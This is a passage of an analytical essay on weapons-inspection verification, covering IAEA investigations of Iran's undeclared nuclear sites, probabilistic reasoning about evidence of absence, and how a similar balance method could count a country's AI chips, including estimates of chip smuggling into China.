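The IAEA has no spies, so it depends on member states, public reports and whatever its own staff notice. Its analysts compare a tip with the state's declarations, old satellite images, trade records and information from other sources. If the tip still looks plausible, the agency asks the state for an explanation, then asks to visit the site and take samples. It has good reason to be careful, because informants often have an interest in the outcome, and some of the intelligence about Iraq in 2003 was forged or mistaken.

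The Iranian opposition group's later tips show how hard it is to tell good tips from bad ones. In July 2003 the group alleged that there was a secret nuclear site at Kolahdouz, in western Tehran (Reuters, *USA*, 2003). In October inspectors visited three locations that matched the claim, saw nothing connected with enrichment and took samples. Other public reports named two sites near the town of Hashtgerd. One was part of an agricultural centre. The other was a laser laboratory called Lashkar Ab'ad, where inspectors saw no sign of enrichment when they visited in August.

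If the inspectors had stopped there, they would have counted Lashkar Ab'ad as another false alarm. But Iran had set up a pilot plant for laser enrichment there in 2000 and used it on uranium until early 2003. It dismantled the equipment in May, the same month the IAEA first asked about the site, and moved it to a store at Karaj. Inspectors learned this by continuing to ask about imported laser equipment, which Iran began to acknowledge in October. The visit found nothing because it came three months too late, which shows that an empty building is weak evidence against a tip when the owner has had time to clear it.

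The IAEA discovered undeclared imports of nuclear material by Iran, which neither tips nor satellites had revealed, by repeatedly asking a supplier country about them. After the supplier finally confirmed the shipments, Iran admitted that it had imported 1,800 kg of uranium compounds in 1991 without reporting them. The admission came about twelve years after the import.

### The archive and the older sites

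In January 2018 Israeli agents broke into a warehouse in Tehran and took tens of thousands of pages and files about Iran's past nuclear weapons work. Iran called the archive a fabrication. The IAEA could check for itself, because the papers and other information pointed to places that inspectors could test.

In September 2018 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, publicly named one of these places, a warehouse at Turquzabad, near Tehran. The IAEA said that it did not take such information at face value, and inspectors went there in February 2019. The containers stored there were gone, but samples contained particles of processed natural uranium. Inspectors also found traces of uranium at Varamin and Marivan, the two sites that Iran opened to them in 2020. The agency believes that Varamin was a pilot plant for processing uranium, which Iran closed in 2003 and mostly demolished in 2004,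 sixteen years before inspectors took samples there.

On 31 May 2025 the IAEA gave its Board a full assessment, which concluded that Varamin, Turquzabad and a site called Lavisan-Shian had belonged to an undeclared, organised nuclear programme that Iran ran until the early 2000s. The IAEA said it had no credible indication that such a programme was continuing. On 12 June the Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. Its resolution accused Iran of "sanitizing locations" and of failing to explain the uranium particles. *IAEA Refers Iran’s Nuclear File to UN Security Council* (2026) quotes the resolution. Its publisher, FDD, is a Washington institute that favours a hard line on Iran, but the quoted wording is the Board's.

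The findings concerned old work and small quantities of uranium. They mattered because Iran's answers about that material had not been credible, and inspectors cannot call a declaration complete until they know where undeclared uranium went.

### What inspectors can say about Iran's uranium

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day, 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged the plants at Natanz and Fordow. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors from the country by the end of the month.

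The IAEA has a good estimate of what Iran had just before the bombing. The figures are in its June 2026 report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions*.

| Enriched uranium on 13 June 2025 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Up to 2 percent U-235, as gas feed | 2,391.1 kg |
| Up to 5 percent, as gas feed | 6,024.4 kg |
| Up to 20 percent, as gas feed | 184.1 kg |
| Up to 60 percent, as gas feed | 440.9 kg |
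| Other chemical forms | 834.4 kg |
| Total | 9,874.9 kg |

Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent. The full 440.9 kg contained up to about 265 kg of U-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. Rafael Grossi, who now heads the IAEA, has said this could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran decided to make them.

The IAEA cannot say how much of this uranium exists today, or where it is. FDD reports that Iran is not believed to have recovered it from Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan, and the United States says it is watching the sites closely. FDD's report may well be right, but nobody has measured the material since the attacks. In early 2026 the IAEA saw vehicles regularly coming and going in satellite images of the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 percent. The images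 could not show what the vehicles carried.

Even a full inspection might not settle the question now. The agency has lost continuity of knowledge, the unbroken record from measurements, seals and cameras that lets it follow material over time. If inspectors returned and found less than 440.9 kg, the rest might be under rubble, or the bombing might have scattered it, or Iran might have taken it. A shortfall of only 42 kg, less than a tenth of the stock, would be one significant quantity. Iran could plausibly attribute a gap of that size to the attacks, whether or not that was true.

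Several attempts to restart inspections have failed. Iran and the IAEA signed an agreement on procedures in Cairo in September 2025, but Iran cancelled it in November, on the day the Board passed another resolution. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. In June, Iran and the United States signed a memorandum on ending the war, and Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported that visits would go ahead, but the only ones that did were to the Bushehr power station. In September the Board reported Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in twenty years. The UK Government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement with France, Germany and the United States, argued that more than a year of patience had produced nothing.

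According to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), Iran told the IAEA in November that it could not discuss monitoring under the threat of attack. The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* reports that Iran also said nobody could guarantee that inspectors' findings would not guide new strikes. Iran's concern is reasonable, because the United States has a seat on the Board, and the Board has asked for reports that include the locations of Iran's uranium. But a government that had moved some of the uranium and wanted to hide this would also benefit greatly from refusing. The IAEA has suggested returning gradually. Inspectors could start with the undamaged sites, where Iran would have less to fear from revealing a location.

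On 12 June 2025, the day of the Board's finding, Iran declared a fourth enrichment plant, in addition to the two at Natanz and the one at Fordow, and said it was at Isfahan. Inspectors were due to see it on 13 June, the day the bombing began. They still do not know exactly where it is or whether it contains nuclear material, and Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) adds that diplomats believe it is in the tunnel complex. This reverses the situation at Fordow, which governments had located before they were sure of its purpose. Iran had stopped applying the modified Code 3.1 again in February 2021, so the old dispute about when it must report a plant has returned.

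### The sites nobody found

| Method | What it caught in Iran | What it missed or could not settle |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting declared sites and material | 1.9 kg of missing gas | Natanz and Fordow |
| Asking suppliers | 1,800 kg of unreported uranium | Centrifuge parts bought through middlemen |
| The opposition group | Natanz, and the company behind Kalaye | The exact purpose of Natanz; nothing turned up at Kolahdouz |
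| Government intelligence | Fordow | What the tunnels were for, until about three years had passed |
| Satellite images | Construction at Natanz, Arak and Fordow | What was inside, and what vehicles took away |
| Environmental sampling | Enriched uranium at Kalaye, traces at demolished sites | How much material there had been, and where else to look |

Outsiders discovered both Natanz and Fordow before either had enriched any uranium, which is encouraging. But the known cases leave out any plant that nobody discovered, so they cannot show how often the methods succeed. If Iran had N secret sites and outsiders had a chance p of finding each one, they would expect to find N × p. Finding two is consistent with two sites that were certain to be found, and also with ten sites that each had a one-in-five chance of being found.

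Biologists have a similar problem when they count fish in a lake, and they solve it by sampling twice. If one search finds a sites, a second finds b, and m are on both lists, the total is roughly:

N = (a × b) / m

If one list has four sites (a), the other has three (b) and two are on both (m), the lists contain five different sites and the formula estimates six, so one is probably still missing. The estimate is reliable only if the searches are independent. In Iran they were not, because the tip about Natanz led to the satellite images, the visit and the samples. When every site on the second list comes from the first, b equals m and the formula gives N = a, which implies that no sites are hidden, regardless of how many Iran had.

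The archive comes closer to an independent check, because it consists of Iran's own papers. It helped lead inspectors to Varamin about fifteen years after the plant had closed, so they had missed at least one site for its entire working life. Varamin was small, though, and a plant with thousands of centrifuges needs more builders, suppliers and guards, any of whom might talk. Most of the papers date from before 2004, so they contain little about what Iran has built since.

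## Deciding how much evidence of absence is enough

Inspectors can work out how far a fruitless search should lower suspicion if someone estimates two numbers. One is p, the chance before the search that the state is hiding a programme. The other is d, the detection probability, or the chance that the search would find a hidden programme if there were one.

A search finds nothing either because inspectors missed a hidden programme, which has a probability of p(1 − d), or because there was nothing to find, which has a probability of 1 − p. Together these come to 1 − pd. The chance that something is hidden after a search finds nothing is therefore:

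p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

Suppose inspectors have a 90 percent chance of finding a hidden programme if one exists (d = 0.9), and they find nothing. An observer who initially put the chance of a hidden programme at 20 percent should now put it at 0.02 ÷ 0.82, or about 2.4 percent. An observer who started at 60 percent should now put it at 0.06 ÷ 0.46, or about 13 percent. To bring the second observer down to 2.4 percent, inspectors would need a search that missed one hidden programme in 60 instead of one in ten.

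This is why the same inspection can reassure observers about one country but not another. Iraq had lied to inspectors for years, so a clean result there deserved less trust than one in a country with no such history. Past lies also affect d, because a government that has fooled inspectors before may do it again. If the more suspicious observer thinks the search had only a 50 percent chance of finding a programme if one existed, the remaining suspicion is 43 percent. An observer who is certain from the start that a programme exists will stay certain after any search that could have missed something.

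Repeating the search helps only up to a point, because a state can start a programme after the inspectors leave. *An evaluation of the sensitivity of acute flaccid paralysis surveillance*, an Australian study of monitoring for polio, describes the same limit for diseases that can return from abroad. Suppose a state without a hidden programme has a 2 percent chance each year of starting one, and each year's search has a 50 percent chance of finding a programme if it exists. After many clean years, the estimated probability of a hidden programme settles at about 2 percent after each search and rises to about 4 percent before the next.

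### Why the detection probability is hard to estimate

A detection probability means little without an assumed size for the hidden programme. Vets have the same problem when showing that a country's cattle are free of a disease. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* (Meletis, Conrady and colleagues, 2024) explains that absolute proof would require a perfect test on every animal. Vets instead choose a "design prevalence", the lowest level of infection they want to be able to detect, and calculate the chance of missing it. With a perfect test and a large population, about 300 random samples give a 95 percent chance of finding a disease that infects 1 percent of animals. If it infects 5 percent, about 60 samples are enough.

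Inspectors can do similar calculations at a declared plant, where they know how many containers there are and how accurate their instruments are, but they have no such information about hidden plants. Listner, Canty and colleagues note in *Quantifying Detection Probabilities for Proliferation Activities in Undeclared Facilities* that a secret plant could be anywhere in a state, that evidence of secret imports could be anywhere in the world, and that nobody knows in advance which clue will matter. For these reasons, experts long considered d impossible to estimate for undeclared sites, but the paper suggests four ways to try.

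The simplest way to estimate the chance of missing a covert programme is to borrow a figure from declared facilities, where a full set of measures can leave a 10 percent chance of missing a violation. Nobody can realistically check whether that figure holds for hidden facilities. Analysts could also use past cases to calculate the share of covert programmes that inspectors missed, but there have been few cases, and nobody can count the programmes that are still secret.

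Another method simulates whether analysts would notice the traces that each nuclear activity tends to leave. It requires a value of p for every state. An agency that must not discriminate between states would have to use the same value for all of them, and Listner and colleagues concede that this hardly reflects reality.

The last method divides the analysts' work into five stages, from planning to reporting, and estimates the chance of an error at each. If every stage had a 10 percent chance of losing a vital clue, the whole process would lose it 41 percent of the time. This method is probably the most useful of the four because it shows an agency which stages to improve, even if the overall estimate is wrong.

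None of these methods gives a very reliable figure, so a range is better. If p is 20 percent and d is between 50 and 90 percent, the remaining suspicion ranges from 11 percent down to 2.4 percent. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of how to verify AI agreements, likewise finds that the combined power of all methods for detecting hidden data centres is hard to estimate from public information.

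### Combining several searches

Suppose inspectors use satellite images, environmental sampling and interviews with former workers, and each method has a 60 percent chance of revealing a hidden programme. If the methods fail independently, the chance that all three fail is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4 percent, so the chance that at least one reveals the programme is about 94 percent. If they all fail in the same cases, the second and third methods add nothing and the chance stays at 60 percent.

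Different detection methods usually miss some, but not all, of the same programmes. Suppose one hidden programme in five is so well concealed that no method can find it, and each method independently finds three-quarters of the rest. Each method then has a 60 percent chance of finding a given programme. Three methods together have a 79 percent chance, and adding more like them could never raise it above 80 percent.

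| How three 60 percent methods fail | Combined chance of detection | Suspicion left from 20 percent | Suspicion left from 60 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 94 percent | 1.6 percent | 8.8 percent |
| One programme in five escapes all three | 79 percent | 5.0 percent | 24 percent |
| All in the same cases | 60 percent | 9.1 percent | 38 percent |

Disease researchers often assume that each survey's chance of missing an infection is independent of the others. *Combining information from surveys of several species* made this assumption when it combined ten years of surveys to estimate the chance that Sweden, Finland and mainland Norway were free of a parasitic tapeworm. The assumption is fairly safe there because a tapeworm does not try to avoid detection. But a government can look for a hiding place that defeats every detection method at once, such as a small guarded site with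 no links to its known nuclear staff or suppliers.

Inspectors should prefer methods that a state would have to defeat in different ways. If they already have one set of records from a ministry, for example, a foreign supplier's invoices add more than a second set from the same ministry.

### The cost of false alarms

Inspectors can also raise an alarm about a state that is hiding nothing. Suppose two of 190 states have hidden programmes, inspectors have a 90 percent chance of detecting each one, and they wrongly suspect 5 percent of the honest states. They can expect about 1.8 correct alarms and 9.4 false ones, so roughly five alarms in six would be wrong.

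Vets retest animals until they have confirmed or dismissed each positive result, and weapons inspectors do the same where checking is easy. In 2002 informants claimed that Iraq had replaced the generators in an underground power station near Mosul with nuclear equipment. The station was meant to pump cold water from the bottom of a reservoir to a hilltop pool, then generate electricity as the water ran back down. Kelley says his team checked the claim with a thermal satellite image. The reservoir's surface was hot in the summer sun but the hilltop pool was cold, so the station was evidently still pumping water.

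Other claims were much harder to check. In 1992 informants said that Iraq had made HEU and buried it in graveyards. Inspectors had already accounted for Iraq's imported HEU and judged that the country could not make its own, so Kelley thought the claim far too weak to justify digging up graves. The claim kept reappearing in the press, and people who wanted sanctions to continue cited it as a lead that inspectors had failed to pursue.

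False alarms also give states less reason to be honest. Listner and colleagues model inspection as a game in which a state weighs what it would gain from a secret programme against what it would lose if caught. If the gain and loss are equal and there are no false alarms, a state should expect to lose by cheating once the chance of detection, d, exceeds 50 percent. At 60 percent, it would expect to lose 0.2 units for every unit at stake. But an honest state would expect to lose just as much if it had a 25 percent chance of being falsely accused and would lose 0.8 units if that happened. Iraq was arguably in a similar position after 1997, when it could no longer expect honesty to bring an end to sanctions.

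How much evidence is enough depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. If wrongly clearing a state would do 20 times as much harm as wrongly accusing it, inspectors should clear it only when the probability of a covert programme is below one in 21, or about 4.8 percent. The observer who ended at 2.4 percent should accept the declaration, and the one who ended at 13 percent should ask for more evidence. Meletis and colleagues also count the cost of the search, so inspectors stop when more searching would cost more than the harm it was likely to prevent.

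Governments should agree on how much evidence will be enough before the search begins, because a hostile government can always find another question to ask. Kelley recalls that as late as 2003 the United States kept pressing his team to say publicly that there were unsettled issues in Iraq. He thought these issues were minor and unlikely ever to be resolved, which would have allowed inspections to go on indefinitely.

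### How the IAEA sets its standards

The IAEA uses detection probabilities in planning, but it does not publish a probability that any state is hiding something. According to its glossary, the target for a state might be a required probability of detecting the diversion of one significant quantity within a set period. The significant quantity is much like a vet's design prevalence, because it sets how small a diversion the inspectors must be able to detect.

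Inspectors must also detect a diversion in time. The IAEA estimates how long a state with everything else ready would need to turn each material into metal bomb parts, and bases its timeliness goals on these "conversion times". *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) quotes the goals below from an earlier edition of the glossary.

| Material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
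|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or HEU metal | 7–10 days | One month |
| Unirradiated plutonium or HEU compounds | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| Plutonium or HEU in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | One year |

The IAEA uses acquisition path analysis to decide where to look. Its staff map the technically plausible routes a state could take to obtain one significant quantity of bomb-ready metal. For example, a state might take used fuel from a declared store, secretly extract the plutonium at a declared plant, and turn it into metal at a hidden workshop. The staff then set objectives for detecting steps along each route. They do not judge whether the state intends to follow any of these routes, so in effect the analysis leaves out p.

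The IAEA does consider six other factors, including the state's nuclear industry, its cooperation and the agency's experience there. It describes all six as objective, and the IAEA (2013) told its Board that its conclusions were independent and based on its own findings.

Each year the agency uses standard wording for its conclusion about each state. IAEA's *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (2020) lists 131 states with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol. The agency drew the broader conclusion for 69 of them. It was still evaluating whether the other 62 had anything undeclared, so it vouched only for their declared material. It also vouched only for declared material in 44 states without a protocol.

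By 2025 the number of states with the broader conclusion had risen to 75, according to an EU statement (2026). Ukraine was not among them, because conditions outside its control stopped inspectors from verifying some of its declared material. The agency found nothing there to suggest a proliferation concern. A state can therefore lose the broader conclusion because inspectors have too little evidence, even if no one suspects it of cheating.

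The IAEA also publishes figures for its work, and Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports that in 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, collected nearly 1,000 samples and bought more than 2,800 satellite images. These figures measure effort, and nobody can convert them into a value of d without knowing what the inspectors were likely to miss.

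### Criticisms and replies

Cochran argues that the IAEA's significant quantities, 8 kg of plutonium and 25 kg of U-235 in HEU, are about eight times too large. His organisation, the Natural Resources Defense Council, estimated that a technically advanced state could build a one-kiloton bomb with 1 kg of plutonium or 2.5 kg of HEU.

The IAEA's figures seem more reasonable for a state with low technical capability, which on the same estimates would need 6 kg of plutonium or 16 kg of HEU for a 20-kiloton bomb. South Africa used about 55 kg of HEU in each of its bombs. A much smaller significant quantity would also be hard to verify. The uncertainty in South Africa's uranium balance was about 21 significant quantities, and it would have been 168 if the significant quantity were one-eighth as large. Still, Cochran is right that under the present figures, a skilled state could divert enough material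 for a bomb without crossing the threshold.

He also objects to the timeliness goals. He accepts the conversion time for HEU metal because he calculates that Los Alamos made the last uranium parts of the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. An inspector who comes once a month could therefore arrive after the bomb is finished. He adds that even a month is too short for diplomatic pressure to work.

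One reply is that the conversion times assume a state has already built secret workshops, tested its methods and made the rest of the bomb. Most states have done none of this, and the preparations would give inspectors other things to find. The advisers who proposed the goals in 1977 also described them as provisional guidelines for planning and did not intend them as requirements. This defence is good for most countries but weak for one with an advanced secret programme, where a late warning would do the most harm.

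Once the IAEA has drawn the broader conclusion, it can reduce some checks at declared facilities, on the reasoning that the state has no hidden plant to process diverted material. This saves money for work elsewhere. But if the conclusion is wrong, inspectors will have missed the hidden plant and will also be less likely to notice material going to it.

The IAEA's broader conclusion, that all nuclear material "remained in peaceful activities", is stronger than the evidence behind it. But the agency promises only credible assurance, and it reviews its conclusions every year and sometimes withdraws them. For 2019, it could no longer draw this conclusion for one state, which the report's summary does not name. Someone has written "Libya" beside the passage on one copy.

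In July 2014 Iraq told the United Nations about some kilograms of undeclared uranium compounds at Mosul. Kelley writes that the IAEA had apparently not known about them when it gave Iraq the broader conclusion in 2012. But elsewhere in the paper he says the agency's conclusion about Iraq covered only diversion, so it is unclear whether this was a failure of the broader conclusion. If the uranium was natural, a few kilograms would be a tiny fraction of the ten tonnes that the IAEA counts as a significant quantity.

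Listner and colleagues want the IAEA to use numbers for undeclared sites too, because otherwise it cannot explain how it divides its budget between checking known plants and looking for unknown ones. The IAEA could reasonably publish a range for d in a standard case, such as a hidden plant able to make one significant quantity a year, and let each government supply its own p. It should not publish figures for individual routes or countries, because a state could use them to decide where to hide a programme.

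### Libya and the other three cases

Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme in December 2003, two months after Britain and other countries had intercepted centrifuge parts on their way there. It also revealed that Pakistan had supplied it with drawings of a nuclear bomb, which Western intelligence agencies had not known about.

Two weapons engineers, Kelley and a French colleague, had one day to study the drawings before the drawings went to the United States and Britain. They worked out what equipment Libya would need to make the parts, then visited about 20 sites that might have it, including missile factories and explosives plants. They spent about 30 person-days in the field. Libya said it had never started work on the weapon itself, and they found this largely true.

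The inspectors' search could easily have missed a site that Libya wanted to hide. No government briefed them, they chose the sites with the Libyan agency that had run the programme, and they travelled in government vehicles. Every site Libya declared was within about 100 km of Tripoli, in a country well over 1,000 km across. Libya also refused to hand over political and financial papers, apparently to protect officials from corruption charges, and it stopped cooperating soon after sanctions ended. Stronger assurance came from outside the inspections. Western agencies knew a lot about Libya's dealings with its suppliers, and the United States removed the centrifuge equipment, so any workshop left behind would have had little equipment to use.

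| | South Africa | Iraq | Iran | Libya |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Wide, by invitation, with suppliers off limits | Very wide on paper, often obstructed, none from 1998 to 2002 | Partial, with refusals and delays; very little since June 2025 | About 20 sites, chosen jointly |
| Records | Good uranium logs; most bomb designs and many policy papers destroyed | Many destroyed or false | Changing accounts, later tested against a captured archive | Few, apart from the bomb drawings |
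| Cooperation | Good after March 1993 | Poor at first, good on nuclear matters by 2002 | Mostly after exposure | Good until sanctions ended |
| Prior suspicion | Moderate, and lower after the 1994 election | Very high | High | Very high, since the parts had been intercepted |
| Outcome | Broader conclusion for 2010 | Invasion; no hidden stockpiles found | Found in non-compliance in 2025; enriched uranium unverified | Equipment removed; broader conclusion by 2018, perhaps lost for 2019 |

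The four cases in the table cannot establish that good records and cooperation lead to a good outcome. South Africa had better records than the others, a small programme and a new government with reasons to expose the old one, so nobody can tell how much each mattered. Iraq was cooperating well on nuclear matters by early 2003, but the United States invaded anyway. All four states had run secret programmes, so the cases cannot show how often inspectors would wrongly suspect a state that had never had one.

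The four historical cases do not let us estimate d, the chance that inspectors detect a covert programme. They were not fair tests of inspection, because the main disclosures came from de Klerk in South Africa, a lost war in Iraq, exiles and intelligence agencies in Iran, and an intercepted shipment in Libya. Even if they had been fair tests and inspectors had found the programme every time, a method that works only half the time would do as well about once in 16 attempts.

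## Counting a country's AI chips

Inspectors could check a declaration of AI chips much as the IAEA checked South Africa's uranium, by working out how many the country ought to have:

chips made at home + imports − exports − verified scrap = declared stock

If the left side is larger, chips are missing from the declaration. Inspectors have to verify the scrap because a state could otherwise write off working chips as broken and move them elsewhere.

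Chips are easier to account for than uranium in one way, because each chip is a separate item with a serial number and nobody has to estimate its contents from a sample. The errors come from the records of who made, sold and received it.

Even small errors matter when a country owns a lot of chips. If a country has acquired 5 million AI chips and its records are accurate to within 2 percent, 100,000 chips could be missing without the balance showing anything unusual. Nvidia's H100 chip, released in 2022, draws up to 700 watts, or about 1,300 watts including its share of the server and network, so 100,000 of them would need about 130 MW before cooling.

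The research group Epoch AI estimates the size of the largest AI data centres from satellite images, permits and other evidence. It measures computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that could do the same amount of arithmetic.

| Site | Power for computing equipment | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 missing H100s | 130 MW | 100,000 |
| Huawei Horinger, China | 170 MW | 81,000 |
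| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | 636 MW | 769,000 |
| Meta Prometheus | 676 MW | 770,000 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |
| SpaceXAI Colossus 2 | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 |

The missing chips would draw about a tenth as much power as Colossus 2 and have about 7 percent of its computing power. A training run that took Colossus 2 a month would take them about 15 months, if both used their chips equally well. But according to Epoch AI, the world's largest AI data centre had only about 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024, and the computing power of the largest has doubled every seven months since August 2024. A 2 percent error could therefore hide a cluster as powerful as the world's largest was two years earlier.

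Whether a gap that size is tolerable depends on the agreement. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines large-scale use as thousands of AI chips running for several months. The records in this example would have to be accurate to within 0.1 percent to reduce the possible gap to 5,000 chips.

A count of chips can also understate the missing computing power, because a state that wanted to cheat would probably hide its best chips. Epoch AI's figures imply that one of Nvidia's newer B200s is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s. If all 100,000 missing chips were B200s, they would equal about 250,000 H100s.

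### Evidence for each part of the balance

The supply chain for AI chips is unusually narrow. A foundry, usually TSMC in Taiwan, makes the processors on silicon discs called wafers. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit beside each processor and feed it data, and a step called advanced packaging joins the two. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* estimates how much of each input the leading designers used in every quarter of 2024 and 2025.

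The scarcest input limits how many chips a country can make. An H100 carries 80 GB of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), for example, so a manufacturer with 8 million GB could finish at most 100,000, however many wafers it had. Inspectors could calculate similar limits for wafers and packaging and take the lowest figure. But the memory limit holds only if they know about all the memory, including any that the state has stockpiled or smuggled.

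Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* (2026) runs the calculation in reverse, converting chip volumes into the wafers, packaging and memory they would have used. Analysts can then compare these amounts with the world's supply. A designer that reported too few chips would have to explain where the remaining inputs went.

To count imports and exports, inspectors would start with sales ledgers and customs records. Outsiders without access to the ledgers have to estimate. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman) describes a dataset of shipments by the major chip designers, drawn from financial reports and company disclosures. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports a separate estimate based on customs records and domestic production data. According to this estimate, about 72 percent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China,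 including the chips China makes itself.

A chip designer's sales records may not show who ends up with each chip. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview with a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, explains that a chip can pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches the user. Inspectors would need records from every company in that chain, and a single missing invoice could leave thousands of chips untraced.

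Physical counts can catch errors in the paperwork, but the serial numbers used to identify servers are easy to copy. In written testimony to the House science committee, Allen quotes a December 2024 investigation by the news site The Information, which reported that when smugglers heard an inspection was coming, they copied the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China and put the copies on other servers. A better check would use something harder to copy, such as a secret key inside the chip.

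Scrapped chips need the same care. If a tenth of the 5 million chips in the example had worn out and inspectors could not confirm what happened to one in five of those, another 100,000 chips would be unaccounted for. The simplest remedy is for inspectors to check each worn-out chip's identity and watch its destruction.

### Estimates of smuggling into China

No country has submitted a chip inventory for international checking, so the best evidence of how well outsiders can count a country's chips comes from China. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and smugglers have been evading the restrictions.

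On 3 December 2026 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he also insisted Nvidia had complied with export controls. According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), this was the first time he had acknowledged that Nvidia's advanced chips were smuggled to China. His admission is good evidence that smuggling happens, since he had a strong incentive to deny it, but it does little to narrow the estimates of how many chips are smuggled.

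The most detailed of these, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), estimates that smugglers had moved about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. The 90 percent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

One half of the estimate starts from the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing from legitimate sales, about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI lowers this figure because some allegations may be false or exaggerated, then raises it to account for undetected smuggling. It assumes that authorities detect between 10 and 80 percent of smuggling, most likely around 25 percent, based partly on how often they catch tax evasion and corporate fraud. This rate is close to a guess, and a rate of 10 percent implies eight times as much smuggling as a rate of 80 percent. This half of the estimate has a median of 530,000.

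The other half starts from the market inside China. It multiplies the number of sellers (between 38 and 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each sold in a year (between about 200 and 12,000), and adds an allowance for buyers who arranged their own smuggling. The median estimate is 700,000 chips.

The two results are close, but they share some evidence. Five cases appear on both lists, and some of the other chips may also have been counted twice, once when they left a supplier and once when they were sold in China. Epoch AI combines the two results by averaging simulated values, which gives a narrower range than either alone. If both methods missed the same kind of smuggling, the range should be wider.

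Two cases supply nearly nine-tenths of the 282,000. In one, prosecutors accuse employees of the American server manufacturer Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of hardware, though the indictment explicitly says only that $510 million of it reached China. The other, a chip balance on a small scale, concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, and Nvidia catalogued about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, which left about 50,000 unaccounted for, more than a third of the imports.

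The missing processors may be in China, but some could have been in transit, in storage or at a site that nobody checked. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports Huang's testimony that Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed. It adds that the company had blocked some efforts to inspect shipments. The Justice Department is also investigating. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* notes that the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist on 23 November.

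Other estimates are somewhat lower. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The quantities sellers gave implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS calls the data patchy and likely unreliable. The newsletter ChinaTalk later extended the CNAS estimate to 2025.

| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents | 90 percent range, H100-equivalents |
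|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–2025 | 378,000 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024–2025 | 466,000 | 663,000 | 294,000–1.6 million |

The agreement between these estimates is weaker support than it would be if they were independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI modelled its estimate of the Chinese market on the CNAS method.

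Trade statistics offer a more independent check. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smugglers have to lie to Malaysian customs but may have no reason to lie to Chinese customs, so smuggling would produce a gap in this direction.

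The research firm SemiAnalysis, which sells data on the chip industry, gives a higher figure. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) say more than 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. At 1,300 watts each, that would be over a million H100s, or fewer of the newer chips, which use more power. One of their arguments is that factories have shipped far more chips than anyone can find in data centres outside China. This argument has the same weakness as the one based on Iraq's missing bombs, because any data centre the firm has overlooked inflates its estimate of smuggled chips.

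Nanos and colleagues also point out that the server imports China reports from Taiwan are 75 times the exports Taiwan reports to China. But they explain that China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it sends them, so a server that passed legally through a third country would also add to the gap. The customs category also includes ordinary servers. Nanos and colleagues therefore rely on prices. Servers from Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for ordinary ones.

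Smugglers have most likely moved several hundred thousand H100-equivalents into China, and possibly more than a million. By Epoch AI's figures, the uncertainty about smuggled chips equals about a third of all the computing power in the country, many times the 2 percent in the worked example. China's government could probably count them much more accurately, because selling the restricted chips is legal there and buyers have little reason to hide them from Beijing. But American prosecutors could use an honest declaration to identify which suppliers to investigate.

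### Chips made in China, rented abroad or waiting at the border

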